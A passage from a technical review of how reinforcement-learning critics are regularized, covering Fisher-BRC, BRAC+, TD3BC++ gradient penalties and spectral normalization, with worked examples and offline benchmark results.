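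Randomness in the environment can smooth these jumps. *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz Bandits for Motion Planning* (2021) tested this for a vehicle whose reward included a yes-or-no collision term. It compared accelerations 0.05 m/s² apart, with a million simulated particles for each, and found that uncertainty about the motion and observations partly smoothed the jump, but less so when the uncertainty was low.

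*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same effect to reach a finite limit without a series. If the probabilities of the next states change smoothly with the action, at a rate of at most L_P, and no value exceeds V_max, then

L_Q ≤ L_r + γ · L_P · V_max

This limit holds despite later instability because the values stay bounded, but it can be very loose. Suppose the cart's actor pushes away from 0 instead of toward it, the position stays between −1 and 1, and each move has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then L_P is about 8 and V_max is 100, so the limit allows the value a slope of up to 790. A critic held to that limit could still contain the false bump, whose slope never exceeds about 11.

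## Fisher-BRC: penalizing the gradient of the critic's departure from the data

A limit on the critic's steepness restricts every slope, including those that lead an actor back toward recorded actions. Fisher-BRC (2021) restricts only the part of the critic that departs from the data. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed, so no new feedback can correct a false peak.

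*Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) describes offline critics' errors away from the data as large and systematically optimistic. Many methods before Fisher-BRC responded to such errors by constraining the actor. BRAC (behavior-regularized actor-critic), for example, subtracts from the actor's objective a penalty that grows as its action distribution departs from the behavior policy's. The critic can still take any value at off-data actions, and a high enough false peak outweighs the penalty.

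### A critic built around the data

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, put the pull toward the data into the critic itself:

Q̂(s,a) = log μ(a|s) + O(s,a)

Here μ(a|s) is the probability density of action a under the behavior policy, and the offset O is a neural network. Nobody gives the program μ, so it first estimates μ by behavior cloning, which is supervised training to predict the recorded actions. The model is a mixture of five normal distributions, squashed to fit the action range. After a million training steps it stays fixed, and critic training adjusts only the offset, to minimize

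mean ( Q̂(s,a) − y )² + λ · mean ‖∇a O(s,ã)‖²

The first term is the usual squared error on recorded actions, with bootstrapped targets y. The second is the gradient penalty, weighted by λ = 0.1 and evaluated at actions ã drawn from the current actor. The actor trains much as in SAC, maximizing Q̂ plus an entropy bonus.

If the offset depended only on the state, the actor could at most copy the general shape of the behavior policy. With no restriction, the offset could cancel log μ everywhere, leaving an ordinary critic. The gradient penalty keeps the critic between these two extremes.

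### Why the penalty is a Fisher divergence

The Fisher divergence compares two distributions through the slopes of their log-densities, which statisticians call scores:

F(p,q) = E[ ‖∇x log p(x) − ∇x log q(x)‖² ], with x drawn from p.

Now take the policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the critic:

π_Q(a|s) = exp( Q̂(s,a) ) / Z(s)

The constant Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires an integral over all actions, but it does not depend on a, so it vanishes from the score. *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) gives this as the reason that the Fisher divergence works with unnormalized models. What remains is

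∇a log π_Q = ∇a Q̂ = ∇a log μ + ∇a O

Subtracting the behavior policy's score from that of π_Q leaves ∇a O, so the Fisher divergence between π_Q and μ is the average of ‖∇a O‖² over actions drawn from π_Q. The penalty above is the same except that it uses the actor's actions, which Kostrikov and colleagues chose because sampling from π_Q takes a lot of computation. An actor with a randomness bonus of weight 1 would converge to π_Q, but SAC adjusts that weight during training, so the actor only approximates π_Q.

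They also show that CQL, the method from which COMs took its penalty, fits the same scheme but measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computing that divergence requires the integral over actions, which CQL estimates by sampling. A million training steps took 16.3 hours with CQL and 7.6 hours with Fisher-BRC, of which 1.4 went to behavior cloning.

### What happens to a false peak

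Suppose the recorded actions in the bump example follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so about 99% of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The log-density is then a constant minus 12.5a². To match the true value of 1 − a² on the data, the offset must cancel most of the quadratic drop, so it equals a constant plus 11.5a² there. Beyond the data, the squared error no longer forces the offset to keep rising, and a flatter offset lowers the penalty.

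If the offset is flat beyond 0.5, the critic's slope at 0.7 is −17.5, while the true slope is −1.4. The false bump adds an upward slope of at most 9.7 to the offset, too little to create a maximum. An actor that starts at 0.9 now passes the bump and reaches 0. The bump would have to be about 1.3 high to stop the actor, compared with 0.11 in the original example.

The penalty also acts on a peak in the offset that is high enough to remain a maximum of the critic. At any such maximum, the offset must rise as steeply as the log-density falls. At 0.7 that slope is 17.5, so the penalty adds 0.1 · 17.5², or about 31, to the loss whenever the actor chooses that action. Training can flatten the peak with almost no change in the squared error on recorded actions.

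The resulting critic underestimates values by design. Without the bump, it estimates the value of action 0.7 at −2.25, though the true value is 0.51, so the actor would miss a real peak there too. The strength of the pull also depends on the units of reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, the critic's errors would typically grow with them, while the slope of log μ would stay the same.

Penalizing the offset's gradient does not control how much the offset differs between separate regions of actions. Suppose the data contains two well-separated clusters of actions, equally common, and the offset is flat on each but 3 higher on one. The policy π_Q then favors that cluster by about 20 to 1, while the penalty is close to zero because few sampled actions fall on the slope between them. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) discusses this as a known flaw of the Fisher divergence,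 and *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching second derivatives as well does not fix it. For an offline actor the flaw is partly useful, because the penalty does not stop the actor from moving to the better cluster, but the actor can just as easily move to the worse one if the offset is wrong.

Kostrikov and colleagues plotted the critic on a task with one state and actions between −1 and 1. The reward is |a| − 0.125 from −0.25 to 0.25 and minus infinity elsewhere, and the dataset holds 1,000 actions spread evenly over the permitted range, so the best actions are at the edges of the data. BRAC's objective peaked either near 0, the worst permitted action, or far outside the data, depending on the strength of its penalty. Fisher-BRC's critic peaked at −0.25 and 0.25 for a range of λ values. The test favored Fisher-BRC because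 the density model had a shape chosen to suit the reward and the penalty covered random actions over the whole range, which is much harder with six action dimensions.

### Scores on the offline benchmark

The main experiments used five datasets for each of three simulated robots, all from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. The "random" data comes from an untrained policy and the "expert" data from a well-trained one. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "medium" data comes from a policy at roughly 30% of expert performance, "medium-replay" from everything that policy did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" from both the medium and the expert policies. Scores are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

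Kostrikov and colleagues trained five runs per dataset and tested each final actor on 10 episodes. The table averages their results over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The CQL results come from their own reimplementation, which did better overall than the original code, and the BRAC results come from the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Fisher-BRC | CQL | BRAC | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
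| Random | 15.4 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| Medium | 73.2 | 46.2 | 53.0 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 40.2 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| Medium-expert | 103.6 | 91.9 | 15.7 | 53.0 |
| Expert | 107.9 | 107.6 | 0.9 | 113.9 |

Almost half of Fisher-BRC's total lead over CQL comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where Fisher-BRC scored 99.4 and CQL scored 30.5. BRAC failed almost completely on expert data, even though plain copying did very well there. This fits the argument that a penalty on the actor cannot prevent the harm done by a bad critic.

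But a simpler penalty on the actor worked. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduced TD3+BC, which changes TD3's actor objective by subtracting the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. It also rescales the critic's values so that the balance between value and penalty does not depend on the size of the rewards. The critic's loss has no gradient penalty and no log-density. Fujimoto and Gu reran Fisher-BRC with its original code and got a total of 974.6 over the 15 datasets, against 979.3 for TD3+BC. Training took 2 hours 12 minutes with Fisher-BRC and 39 minutes with TD3+BC. So BRAC's collapse does not show that an offline method has to reshape the critic, and Fisher-BRC's scores alone are weak evidence that false peaks were the obstacle.

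Other parts of the implementation also contributed. Kostrikov and colleagues add 5 to the reward at every step because CQL's loss has the same effect implicitly. With γ = 0.99, this bonus raises the value of staying upright by as much as 500, because an episode ends when the robot falls. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the bonus along with other changes, such as the larger networks, scores dropped sharply on many datasets.

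They also mixed random and expert data half and half. Fisher-BRC did well on HalfCheetah and Hopper but scored only 32.0 on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 37.3 across runs, while CQL scored 100.3. TD3+BC also did poorly on Walker2d, scoring 28.8. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that behavior cloning works poorly on the Walker2d expert data, and both methods rely on staying close to recorded actions.

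### Two ablations

Kostrikov and colleagues varied the penalty's weight while keeping the log-density in the critic. With λ = 0, the method collapsed on most tasks, and some runs produced invalid numbers. So the log-density alone is not enough, presumably because an unrestricted offset can overwhelm it. With λ = 1, results were steadier on expert data but worse on medium data. A heavy penalty stops the offset from canceling the log-density even where data is plentiful, so the actor stays near the most common actions, which is harmless when an expert chose them.

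They then did the reverse, adding the gradient penalty to an ordinary SAC critic without the log-density. The penalty did not improve SAC on the offline datasets.

This result counts somewhat against the view that offline critics fail because of steep slopes, since the penalty acts directly on steepness. A likely explanation is that flattening a critic does not move its maxima. If the penalty shrank the whole critic in the bump example to a tenth of its height, every slope would be a tenth as steep, but the actor would still stop at 0.696. The penalty is also zero at the top of the peak, where an ordinary critic has no slope. SAC samples some actions on the sides of the peak, but there the penalty reduces correct slopes along with false ones. In Fisher-BRC, by contrast, the penalty shrinks the offset but does not weaken the pull of log μ, so the balance between them changes.

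A critic that wrongly rises toward the edge of the action range can also cause the whole failure by itself, even if the slope is gentle. Nothing made the SAC critic rate recorded actions above others, and limiting its steepness would not change that.

The ablation does not rule out sharp peaks as part of the problem. Kostrikov and colleagues reported returns but did not measure whether the penalized SAC critic had become smooth, or whether its actor stopped on a peak or drifted off the data. The penalty may have fixed the sharp peaks while drift off the data still ruined the result. That would fit the later choice by Gao and colleagues to add a plain gradient penalty to TD3+BC, which already pulls its actor toward the data.

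Reversing the direction of the Fisher divergence moves the penalty from the actor's actions to the recorded ones, so it no longer directly flattens peaks away from the data. Kostrikov and colleagues nevertheless observed informally that this made no large difference in early experiments. Perhaps a network that is flat at the recorded actions tends to stay flat nearby, or perhaps the actor rarely strayed far enough from them for the choice to matter.

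### Offline results of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score higher than Fisher-BRC on the same robots, but D4RL has since revised its datasets, and Fujimoto and Gu warn against comparing scores across versions. TD3+BC has scores on both versions, so it allows an indirect comparison. On the original medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, nine in all, Fisher-BRC averages 70.2 and TD3+BC averages 70.3 in Fujimoto and Gu's results. On the revised datasets, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list TD3+BC at 74.9 and their own method, BFQ, at 92.8. Fisher-BRC would probably also score in the mid-70s on the revised datasets, well behind BFQ.

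BFQ has no penalty on the critic's gradient. Its critic trains on ordinary bootstrapped targets, using the minimum of two estimates, and its actor is a generative model that can represent several separate clusters of actions. Diffusion Q-learning, an earlier method that combines TD3+BC's basic design with such an actor, scores 89.0 in the same comparison. Much of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from imitating the data more accurately, and little from smoother critics.

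The gap may be smaller than it looks. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that many offline methods owe part of their scores to tuning on the test environment, to different extents in different papers. Nguyen and colleagues tried seven values of BFQ's main setting and chose one for each task, whereas Fisher-BRC used λ = 0.1 for all its main results. Training lengths also differ. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists published results after one, two and three million steps.

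The closest recent relative of Fisher-BRC is SMAC, by de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*. It keeps an ordinary critic network but trains the action gradient to match a multiple of the data's score:

mean ‖∇a Q̂(s,a) − c(s) · g(s,a)‖²

Here g is a diffusion model's estimate of the score, conditioned on high returns so that it points toward the better actions in the data. The learned factor c(s) lets the pull adapt to the scale of the values. Half of the actions in this average come from the actor and half from the whole action range, so the penalty also covers actions the actor has not produced.

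De Lara and Shkurti tested what happens when the actor and critic continue training online with plain SAC, which doesn't pull them toward the data. Actors from TD3+BC initially got worse on five of six tasks, while those from SMAC didn't get worse on any. On four of the six, the reward lost during online training was 34% to 58% lower with SMAC than with the best alternative. One would expect this if TD3+BC restrains its actor but leaves errors in the critic, which mislead the actor once the restraint is gone. De Lara and Shkurti instead explain the results by low-reward regions between the networks' parameters before and after online training. They did not plot the critics over actions or include Fisher-BRC in their comparison.

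## Penalties that grow away from the data: BRAC+ and constraint relaxation

In tests by Kostrikov and colleagues, a gradient penalty did not help an offline SAC agent that had nothing else keeping it near the data. Two other offline methods add such a penalty to an ordinary critic, but they also constrain the actor to stay near the recorded actions, so the penalty only has to limit the damage when the actor strays despite that constraint.

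### The BRAC+ loss

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, built on the simpler version of BRAC. Its actor π must stay within a set Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the behavior policy μ. This divergence is the average of log π − log μ over the actor's own actions, so it is large when the actor favors actions that are improbable in the data. BRAC+ leaves this constraint in place and trains the critic to minimize

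mean ( Q̂(s,a) − y )² + λ · mean [ ‖∇a Q̂(s,ã)‖ · f( KL(π‖μ) ) ]

In the second term, ã is an action drawn from the actor, and f is the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Softplus is 0.69 at a divergence of 0, 3.05 at 3 and 7.00 at 7. The penalty therefore never reaches zero, and it grows almost in proportion to the divergence once the actor is well away from the data. Dual gradient descent raises the weight λ while a constraint is violated and lowers it when there is slack.

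### Estimates that keep rising

The penalty is meant to stop the critic's estimates from growing without limit, which Zhang and colleagues argue can happen even when the actor stays close to the data. Their theorem covers one round of training. First, the actor shifts to actions that the critic rates higher. The critic then trains on new targets, which could cancel the gain. Under the theorem, the gain remains if the average estimate at the behavior policy's actions rises by more than √(KL/2) times the largest change at any action. If this happens in every round, the estimate at the actor's actions keeps rising.

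This doesn't prove that the estimates diverge, because a rising sequence can level off, and estimates should rise while a policy is improving. The condition also cannot be met once the KL divergence reaches 2, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. On random and medium-replay data, BRAC+ lets the KL divergence rise to 3 above its minimum, so the theorem doesn't cover an actor that reaches this limit.

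The experiments are better evidence. Without the penalty, the average estimate diverged on three of six datasets: Hopper random, Hopper medium-replay and Walker2d medium. Adding the penalty lowered the estimates. Zhang and colleagues attribute the divergence to very large slopes in states with little data, but they plotted only the estimates, not the slopes.

BRAC+ also argues, but does not prove, that the penalty guarantees convergence. Its argument is that if the critic gets flatter as the actor moves away from the data, there is always a local maximum where the actor can settle. The remedy in BRAC+ therefore includes a local maximum that the true value may not have.

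### Scores, and a dataset where the penalty hurt

The table averages the normalized scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The BRAC+ results come from three runs per dataset, and the BRAC results come from the better of its two versions.

| Dataset | BRAC+ | CQL | BRAC | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 55.0 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 55.0 | 40.5 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
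| Medium-expert | 97.6 | 90.7 | 41.4 | 51.4 |

Overall, BRAC+ averaged 55.6 and CQL 52.4. The largest gain was on Hopper medium-replay, where BRAC+ scored 72.6 and CQL 48.6, but the standard deviation across the three BRAC+ runs was 22.2. Fisher-BRC's published scores on the four kinds of data in the table average 58.1, slightly higher than BRAC+.

Removing the penalty usually made performance decline after some training. On Hopper medium-replay, however, the actor did better without the penalty in the BRAC+ variant that measured distance by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples from two distributions. Zhang and colleagues concede that the penalty had suppressed correct generalization. Some actions unlike the recorded ones were good, but the actor could not use the flattened critic to find them.

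If the recorded actions form two clusters, an actor that chooses actions halfway between them can still have a small MMD, even though the data contains almost no such actions. MMD did about as well as the KL divergence on Hopper medium-replay but far worse on the HalfCheetah and Walker2d medium-expert data.

Zhang and colleagues expected their method to fail on a dataset with a few expert trajectories among many poor ones. The actor would imitate the expert, make small errors, and end up in states the expert never visited.

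### Exploding gradients on contaminated data

Gao and colleagues tested mixtures of this kind by replacing the last 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of an expert dataset with steps from a random policy. They trained TD3+BC on each mixture, as well as BEAR, which limits the actor's MMD from the data. On Walker2d, both methods improved at first and then collapsed when 30% or more of the data was random.

To find out why, they measured the squared distance between the actor's actions and the recorded ones, separately for expert and random data, and tracked its 75th percentile during training. The actor stayed close to the expert's actions throughout, but in states from the random data it drifted away from the recorded actions, and this drift coincided with the collapse. The critic's action gradients also became extremely large.

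Gao and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As the actor improves, it stops copying the random actions, so the critic has to estimate values for unfamiliar actions in those states. Its errors enter the training targets and produce steep slopes, which push the actor toward even less familiar actions. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which step came first. The large gradients don't show that there were false peaks either, because a critic whose values rise steeply toward the edge of the action range would also have large gradients.

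Their remedy penalizes only slopes above 1:

λ · mean [ max( 0, ‖∇a Q̂(s,a)‖ − 1 ) ]²

This penalty, unlike the one in BRAC+, has no factor for distance from the data. For each state in the batch, it uses 16 random actions drawn from the whole action range. The weight λ is 1 on all but one task.

### Loosening the constraint

A second change affects the actor. TD3+BC pulls the actor toward every recorded action equally, including the bad ones. Gao and colleagues multiply the squared distance by

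W = ( Q̂(s,a) − Q_min ) / ( Q_max − Q_min )

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest estimates for recorded actions in the current batch. If these are 20 and 120, a recorded action with an estimate of 95 gets a weight of 0.75, and the lowest-rated action gets none. Because the comparison runs across states, a good action in a bad state can also get a low weight. Gao and colleagues consider an existing alternative superior, which weights actions by their advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the average one in the same state.

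The table shows the scores on Walker2d. TD3BC++ is TD3+BC with both changes. IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains its critic only on recorded actions and has no gradient penalty.

| Share of random data | TD3+BC | TD3BC++ | Fisher-BRC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104.5 | 102.9 | 75.6 | 105.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 100.0 | 105.2 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 95.0 | 102.9 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 82.5 | 92.2 |
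| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

These gains are large, but the problem did not occur everywhere. On Hopper, ordinary TD3+BC still scored 112.0 with 70% random data. Over all 18 datasets for the three robots, the two changes added a total of 341 points, 266 of which came from the last three rows of the table.

The changes also improved TD3+BC on tasks with a simulated robotic hand. In the door-opening task, replacing 30% of the expert data with data from an imitation policy cut TD3+BC's score from 103.7 to 0, while TD3BC++ scored 105.2. But IQL had a higher total score across the hand tasks, 1,963 against 1,861 for TD3BC++. If the critic never has to estimate the value of the actor's actions during its own training, the loop cannot start, and there may be less need to control the critic's slopes.

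### Did the penalty turn the actor into an imitator?

On the original Hopper medium data, TD3BC++ scored 30.8, close to behavior cloning (30.0) and far below TD3+BC (99.5). Lowering λ from 1 to 0.02 raised the TD3BC++ score to 100.1.

The actor's objective may explain this. TD3+BC divides the critic's estimate by its average size and multiplies it by a constant α, usually 2.5. If estimates average 250 and the penalty holds the critic's slope at 1, the critic term has a gradient of 2.5/250, or 0.01. The imitation term's gradient points the other way and is twice the distance from the recorded action, so the two balance at a distance of 0.005, and the actor can do little except copy that action.

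This would also fit the ablation on Walker2d. With 30% or 50% random data, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty alone prevented complete collapse, and that adding the weights W brought the actor to expert level. An actor that mostly copies highly rated actions would behave this way. The weights in turn depend on the penalty, because the critic reliably distinguished expert actions from random ones only with the penalty.

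Another interpretation is that the penalty lets the policy rely less on imitation. On the hand tasks, TD3+BC with the penalty could tolerate a larger α, which gives the critic more weight relative to imitation. But when the critic's slopes are flatter, a larger α may only restore the critic's former influence.

### Penalizing the slope or its excess

In the bump example, correct slopes never exceed 2 in size, while slopes on the side of the false bump reach about 11. A penalty on the squared slope reduces all of them, steep ones most. A penalty on the excess over 2 does not affect correct slopes but still acts on the bump. A threshold of 1 would wrongly flatten the critic near the ends of the action range, where the correct slope approaches 2.

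BRAC+ penalizes the slope without squaring it, so the penalty pushes a slope of 0.1 toward zero as strongly as a slope of 10. This affects gentle slopes most relative to their size, and they may be the only signal the actor can follow when the critic is nearly flat.

The threshold for an excess penalty is hard to choose because if all rewards are ten times larger, the correct slopes are too. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 1 everywhere, although their theorem gives a limit that depends on the reward and the number of action dimensions.

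*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* estimates the threshold during training. It uses a learned model of the environment to find the steepest reward slope in a batch, then multiplies it by √N / (1 − γ), where N is the number of action dimensions. With eight dimensions and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 283. A threshold this loose rarely blocks correct slopes, but it may allow tall false peaks.

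Researchers have compared similar penalties on the networks that score images when training image generators. The usual penalty pushes the network's slope toward 1 from both sides, while the excess-only version penalizes only slopes above 1. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that the two-sided version did better in 100 comparisons and the excess-only version in 77, which was not a significant difference. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) favored the excess-only version because training was more stable and depended less on λ. The reason to avoid the two-sided penalty is stronger for a critic over actions, because the correct slope at a smooth peak inside the action range is 0.

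According to *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), gradient penalties centered on 0 had also worked well for image generators, though the theory behind all of them was still lacking.

### Costs

An ordinary critic update needs one backward pass, which computes how the error changes with each network parameter. A gradient penalty also requires computing how the critic's slope with respect to the action changes with each parameter. The software differentiates the critic with respect to the action, keeps a record of that calculation, and differentiates the result with respect to the parameters, which takes extra time and memory. Gao and colleagues applied the penalty only on every fifth training step, and a million steps of TD3BC++ took 173 minutes, compared with 160 for TD3+BC.

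The slope can be measured at the actor's own actions or at random ones. The actor's gradient matters at its own actions, but measuring only there misses peaks it has not yet reached. Random actions cover the whole range, but only sparsely when there are many dimensions. In the worked example, the bump affects about 15% of the range, so 16 random actions have a 93% chance of including at least one in that region. With six dimensions and the same share in each, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

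Gao and colleagues nevertheless found no clear difference between applying the penalty at random actions, recorded actions and the actor's own. If the penalty worked by flattening particular false peaks, the choice should have mattered. It may instead flatten the whole network, since all actions share the same parameters. Penalizing slopes with respect to the state performed much worse.

A penalty can also slow the critic's learning. For this reason, *HG2P* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used five critic updates for each actor update, instead of TD3's usual two. *Guided Cooperation* had done the same, and both took the number five from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. Gao and colleagues kept TD3's ratio, so the extra updates are not always necessary.

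HG2P controls a robot with a higher policy that sets subgoals and a lower policy that moves toward them. It penalizes the lower critic's slopes with respect to the state and the subgoal, not the action. This penalty needs no learned model of the environment, and it worked better than the action penalty in a large maze, where such a model became inaccurate. But it took more computing time, was more sensitive to λ, and did worse in a maze with random disturbances.

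### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) added λ‖∇a Q̂‖² to TD3's critic loss in ordinary online training. They wanted steadier actions, but they also reported returns.

| λ | LunarLander return | Walker return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 4,834 |
| 0.01 | 196 | 5,012 |
| 0.1 | 203 | 4,990 |
| 1 | 180 | 4,142 |
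| 10 | not reported | 484 |

Small penalty weights raised the return on Walker by less than 4%. On LunarLander, every reported weight lowered the return, and none made the actions steadier. An online learner gets corrective feedback, so it may benefit less from the penalty than an offline learner.

*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) studies a policy update that depends directly on the critic's gradient at the policy's own action, and suggests that the update fails because of critic errors at that action. It adds a penalty that lowers the critic's value there relative to the value at the recorded action. The penalty needs no extra samples because the policy update has already drawn the action.

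*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) also changes the critic's values instead of its slopes. It adds noise to recorded actions and lowers each noisy action's training target by its squared distance from the recorded one. The critic's values then fall more and more steeply with distance from the data, whereas a gradient penalty would flatten that slope.

Lowering values can itself create steep slopes. *RankQ* (2026) tracked critics' action gradients on a robotic cube-stacking task and found large spikes during offline training with CQL, which lowers estimates for actions outside the data. The spikes later shrank. Some of this steepness may be useful, because a sharp drop at the edge of the data pushes the actor back toward the data. A large gradient alone is therefore not a reliable sign of a faulty critic.

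*Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, controls the error in the action gradient by penalizing higher derivatives with respect to the action. The earlier ripple, 0.01 · sin(200a), shows why this helps. Its slope reaches 2, the same as the steepest slope of the correct function, 1 − a², so a limit on slopes alone can't separate them. But its second derivative reaches 400, while that of 1 − a² has magnitude 2.

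## Limiting steepness through the network's weights: spectral and layer normalization

A gradient penalty flattens the critic only where training measures the slope, and random samples cover a six-dimensional action space very sparsely. A limit on the network's weights applies at every state and action. Spectral normalization limits how steep each layer can be. Layer normalization rescales each layer's outputs, which limits their size rather than the layer's steepness.

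### A product of layers

Each layer of a typical critic multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector called a bias, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The matrix's largest singular value, σ, is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most σ. When layers follow one another, their limits multiply:

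L̂ ≤ σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_N

*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) writes out this bound for a critic, but only to show that a finite constant exists. The bound is a poor estimate of the actual steepness. Suppose one layer stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks another to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the two layers stretch nothing, but the bound is 100, and with three such pairs it is a million.

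This problem is milder with random weights. With a common initialization for ReLU layers of 256 units, σ is about 2.8, although each layer roughly preserves the length of a typical signal. The bound is then 64 after four layers and 4,096 after eight, while the slope at a typical input stays around 1. Even a bound of 64 would allow the false bump in the worked example, whose sides have slopes of up to about 11.

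Because the bound is loose, a strict limit on it also flattens the network more than the limit requires. Dividing each of the four random layers by 2.8 lowers the bound to 1, but it lowers the typical slope to about 1/64. Training can recover some of that slope by aligning the directions that successive layers stretch most.

### Power iteration

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ, so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Computing σ exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It multiplies a vector u by W, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies that by the transpose of W. The length of the final vector is the estimate of σ, and its direction becomes the next u.

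Each round increases the share of u that lies along the direction W stretches most. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and u starts with equal parts of both directions, the first estimate of the largest singular value is 2.86 and the second is 2.998. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change slowly and u carries over to the next step.

### Deeper actors and critics

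In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) asked why reinforcement learning still used small networks when other fields had gained so much from large ones. They trained SAC and DDPG agents from camera images on the DeepMind control suite, a collection of simulated control tasks. Their larger critic had four blocks of the kind used in language models, each with layer normalization and a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. The actor had two.

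The larger networks did worse on many of the 15 SAC tasks, sometimes catastrophically. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, the larger critic had a higher loss even on its own training data, which is evidence against overfitting. The gradients of both the actor and the critic grew during training and had large spikes, especially the actor's. Bjorck and colleagues hypothesize that the gradient explodes as it passes back through the critic's layers to the actor.

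The actor's gradient contains the critic's action gradient as a factor, so a steep critic would cause such spikes. But a steep actor could cause them too, and the paper has no plots of the critic over actions.

Spectral normalization made the larger networks trainable. The table gives DDPG's mean returns over 10 runs.

| Task | Small network | Larger network | Larger network with spectral normalization |
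|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

With SAC, the larger normalized network had a higher mean than the small one on all 15 tasks, and averaged 782 against 641. Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment, averaged 605. Some of the differences are uncertain, such as 586 ± 381 against 298 ± 353 on the pendulum. The two networks also differ in both size and normalization, so the last two columns of the table are better evidence for the effect of normalization alone.

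Bjorck and colleagues left the first and last layers of both networks unnormalized, so the critic as a whole could still have a slope much greater than 1. Skip connections loosen the limit further. A block that adds its input to a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2, so four blocks can reach 16 before counting the effect of layer normalization.

### Normalizing every layer, or only one

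Normalizing every layer, which strictly limits the steepness of the whole critic, hurt performance in Atari games in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021). The critics in that study read the state and output one value for each of a few discrete actions. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so there is no separate actor and no action gradient.

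*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains that the true value need not be smooth. In Pong, for example, an action's value can depend on the few pixels that show the ball and the paddle. In a small classification example in the thesis, a network whose layers are each limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits two crescents of points poorly. Raising the limit to 10 fixes this, as does scaling up the data's coordinates.

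The choice of units matters as much for continuous actions. With six action dimensions between −1 and 1, opposite corners of the action space are about 4.9 apart. A critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore can't rate one action more than about 4.9 above another in the same state, whether rewards are around 1 or in the thousands.

Normalizing a single layer worked much better. Gogianu and colleagues chose the second-to-last layer, which has the most weights. They tested agents on 54 games, with scores scaled so that human performance is 100. Normalization raised the mean score of DQN, a standard agent, from 358 to 720 and its median from 119 to 178. For C51, which predicts a distribution of returns, the mean rose from 779 to 1,073 and the median from 182 to 248. These scores are higher than those of Rainbow, which adds several algorithmic improvements to C51 and had a mean of 855 and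 a median of 227.

### One limit for state and action

A critic for continuous actions usually takes the state and the action joined into one vector. The first layer's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any change in that vector, and the change it stretches most may be mainly in the state. Suppose the layer stretches one change in the state by 10, its maximum, but stretches no change in the action by more than 1. Spectral normalization divides all the layer's weights by 10, so the layer then scales any change in the action by at most 0.1. The actor's signal weakens because the layer is sensitive to the state.

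A gradient penalty can limit steepness with respect to the action alone. Bjorck and colleagues left the first layer unnormalized, which lets the network weight state and action separately, but the later layers work on mixtures of the two, so normalizing those layers limits steepness in both.

Gogianu and colleagues show that if the biases are rescaled to match, normalizing a layer of a ReLU network is the same as dividing the network's output by σ, the layer's spectral norm. This leaves every maximum where it was, as does a gradient penalty that shrinks the whole critic. Spectral normalization can therefore remove a false peak only if the biases are not rescaled this way or if it changes how the critic trains afterward.

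### Smoothness or easier optimization?

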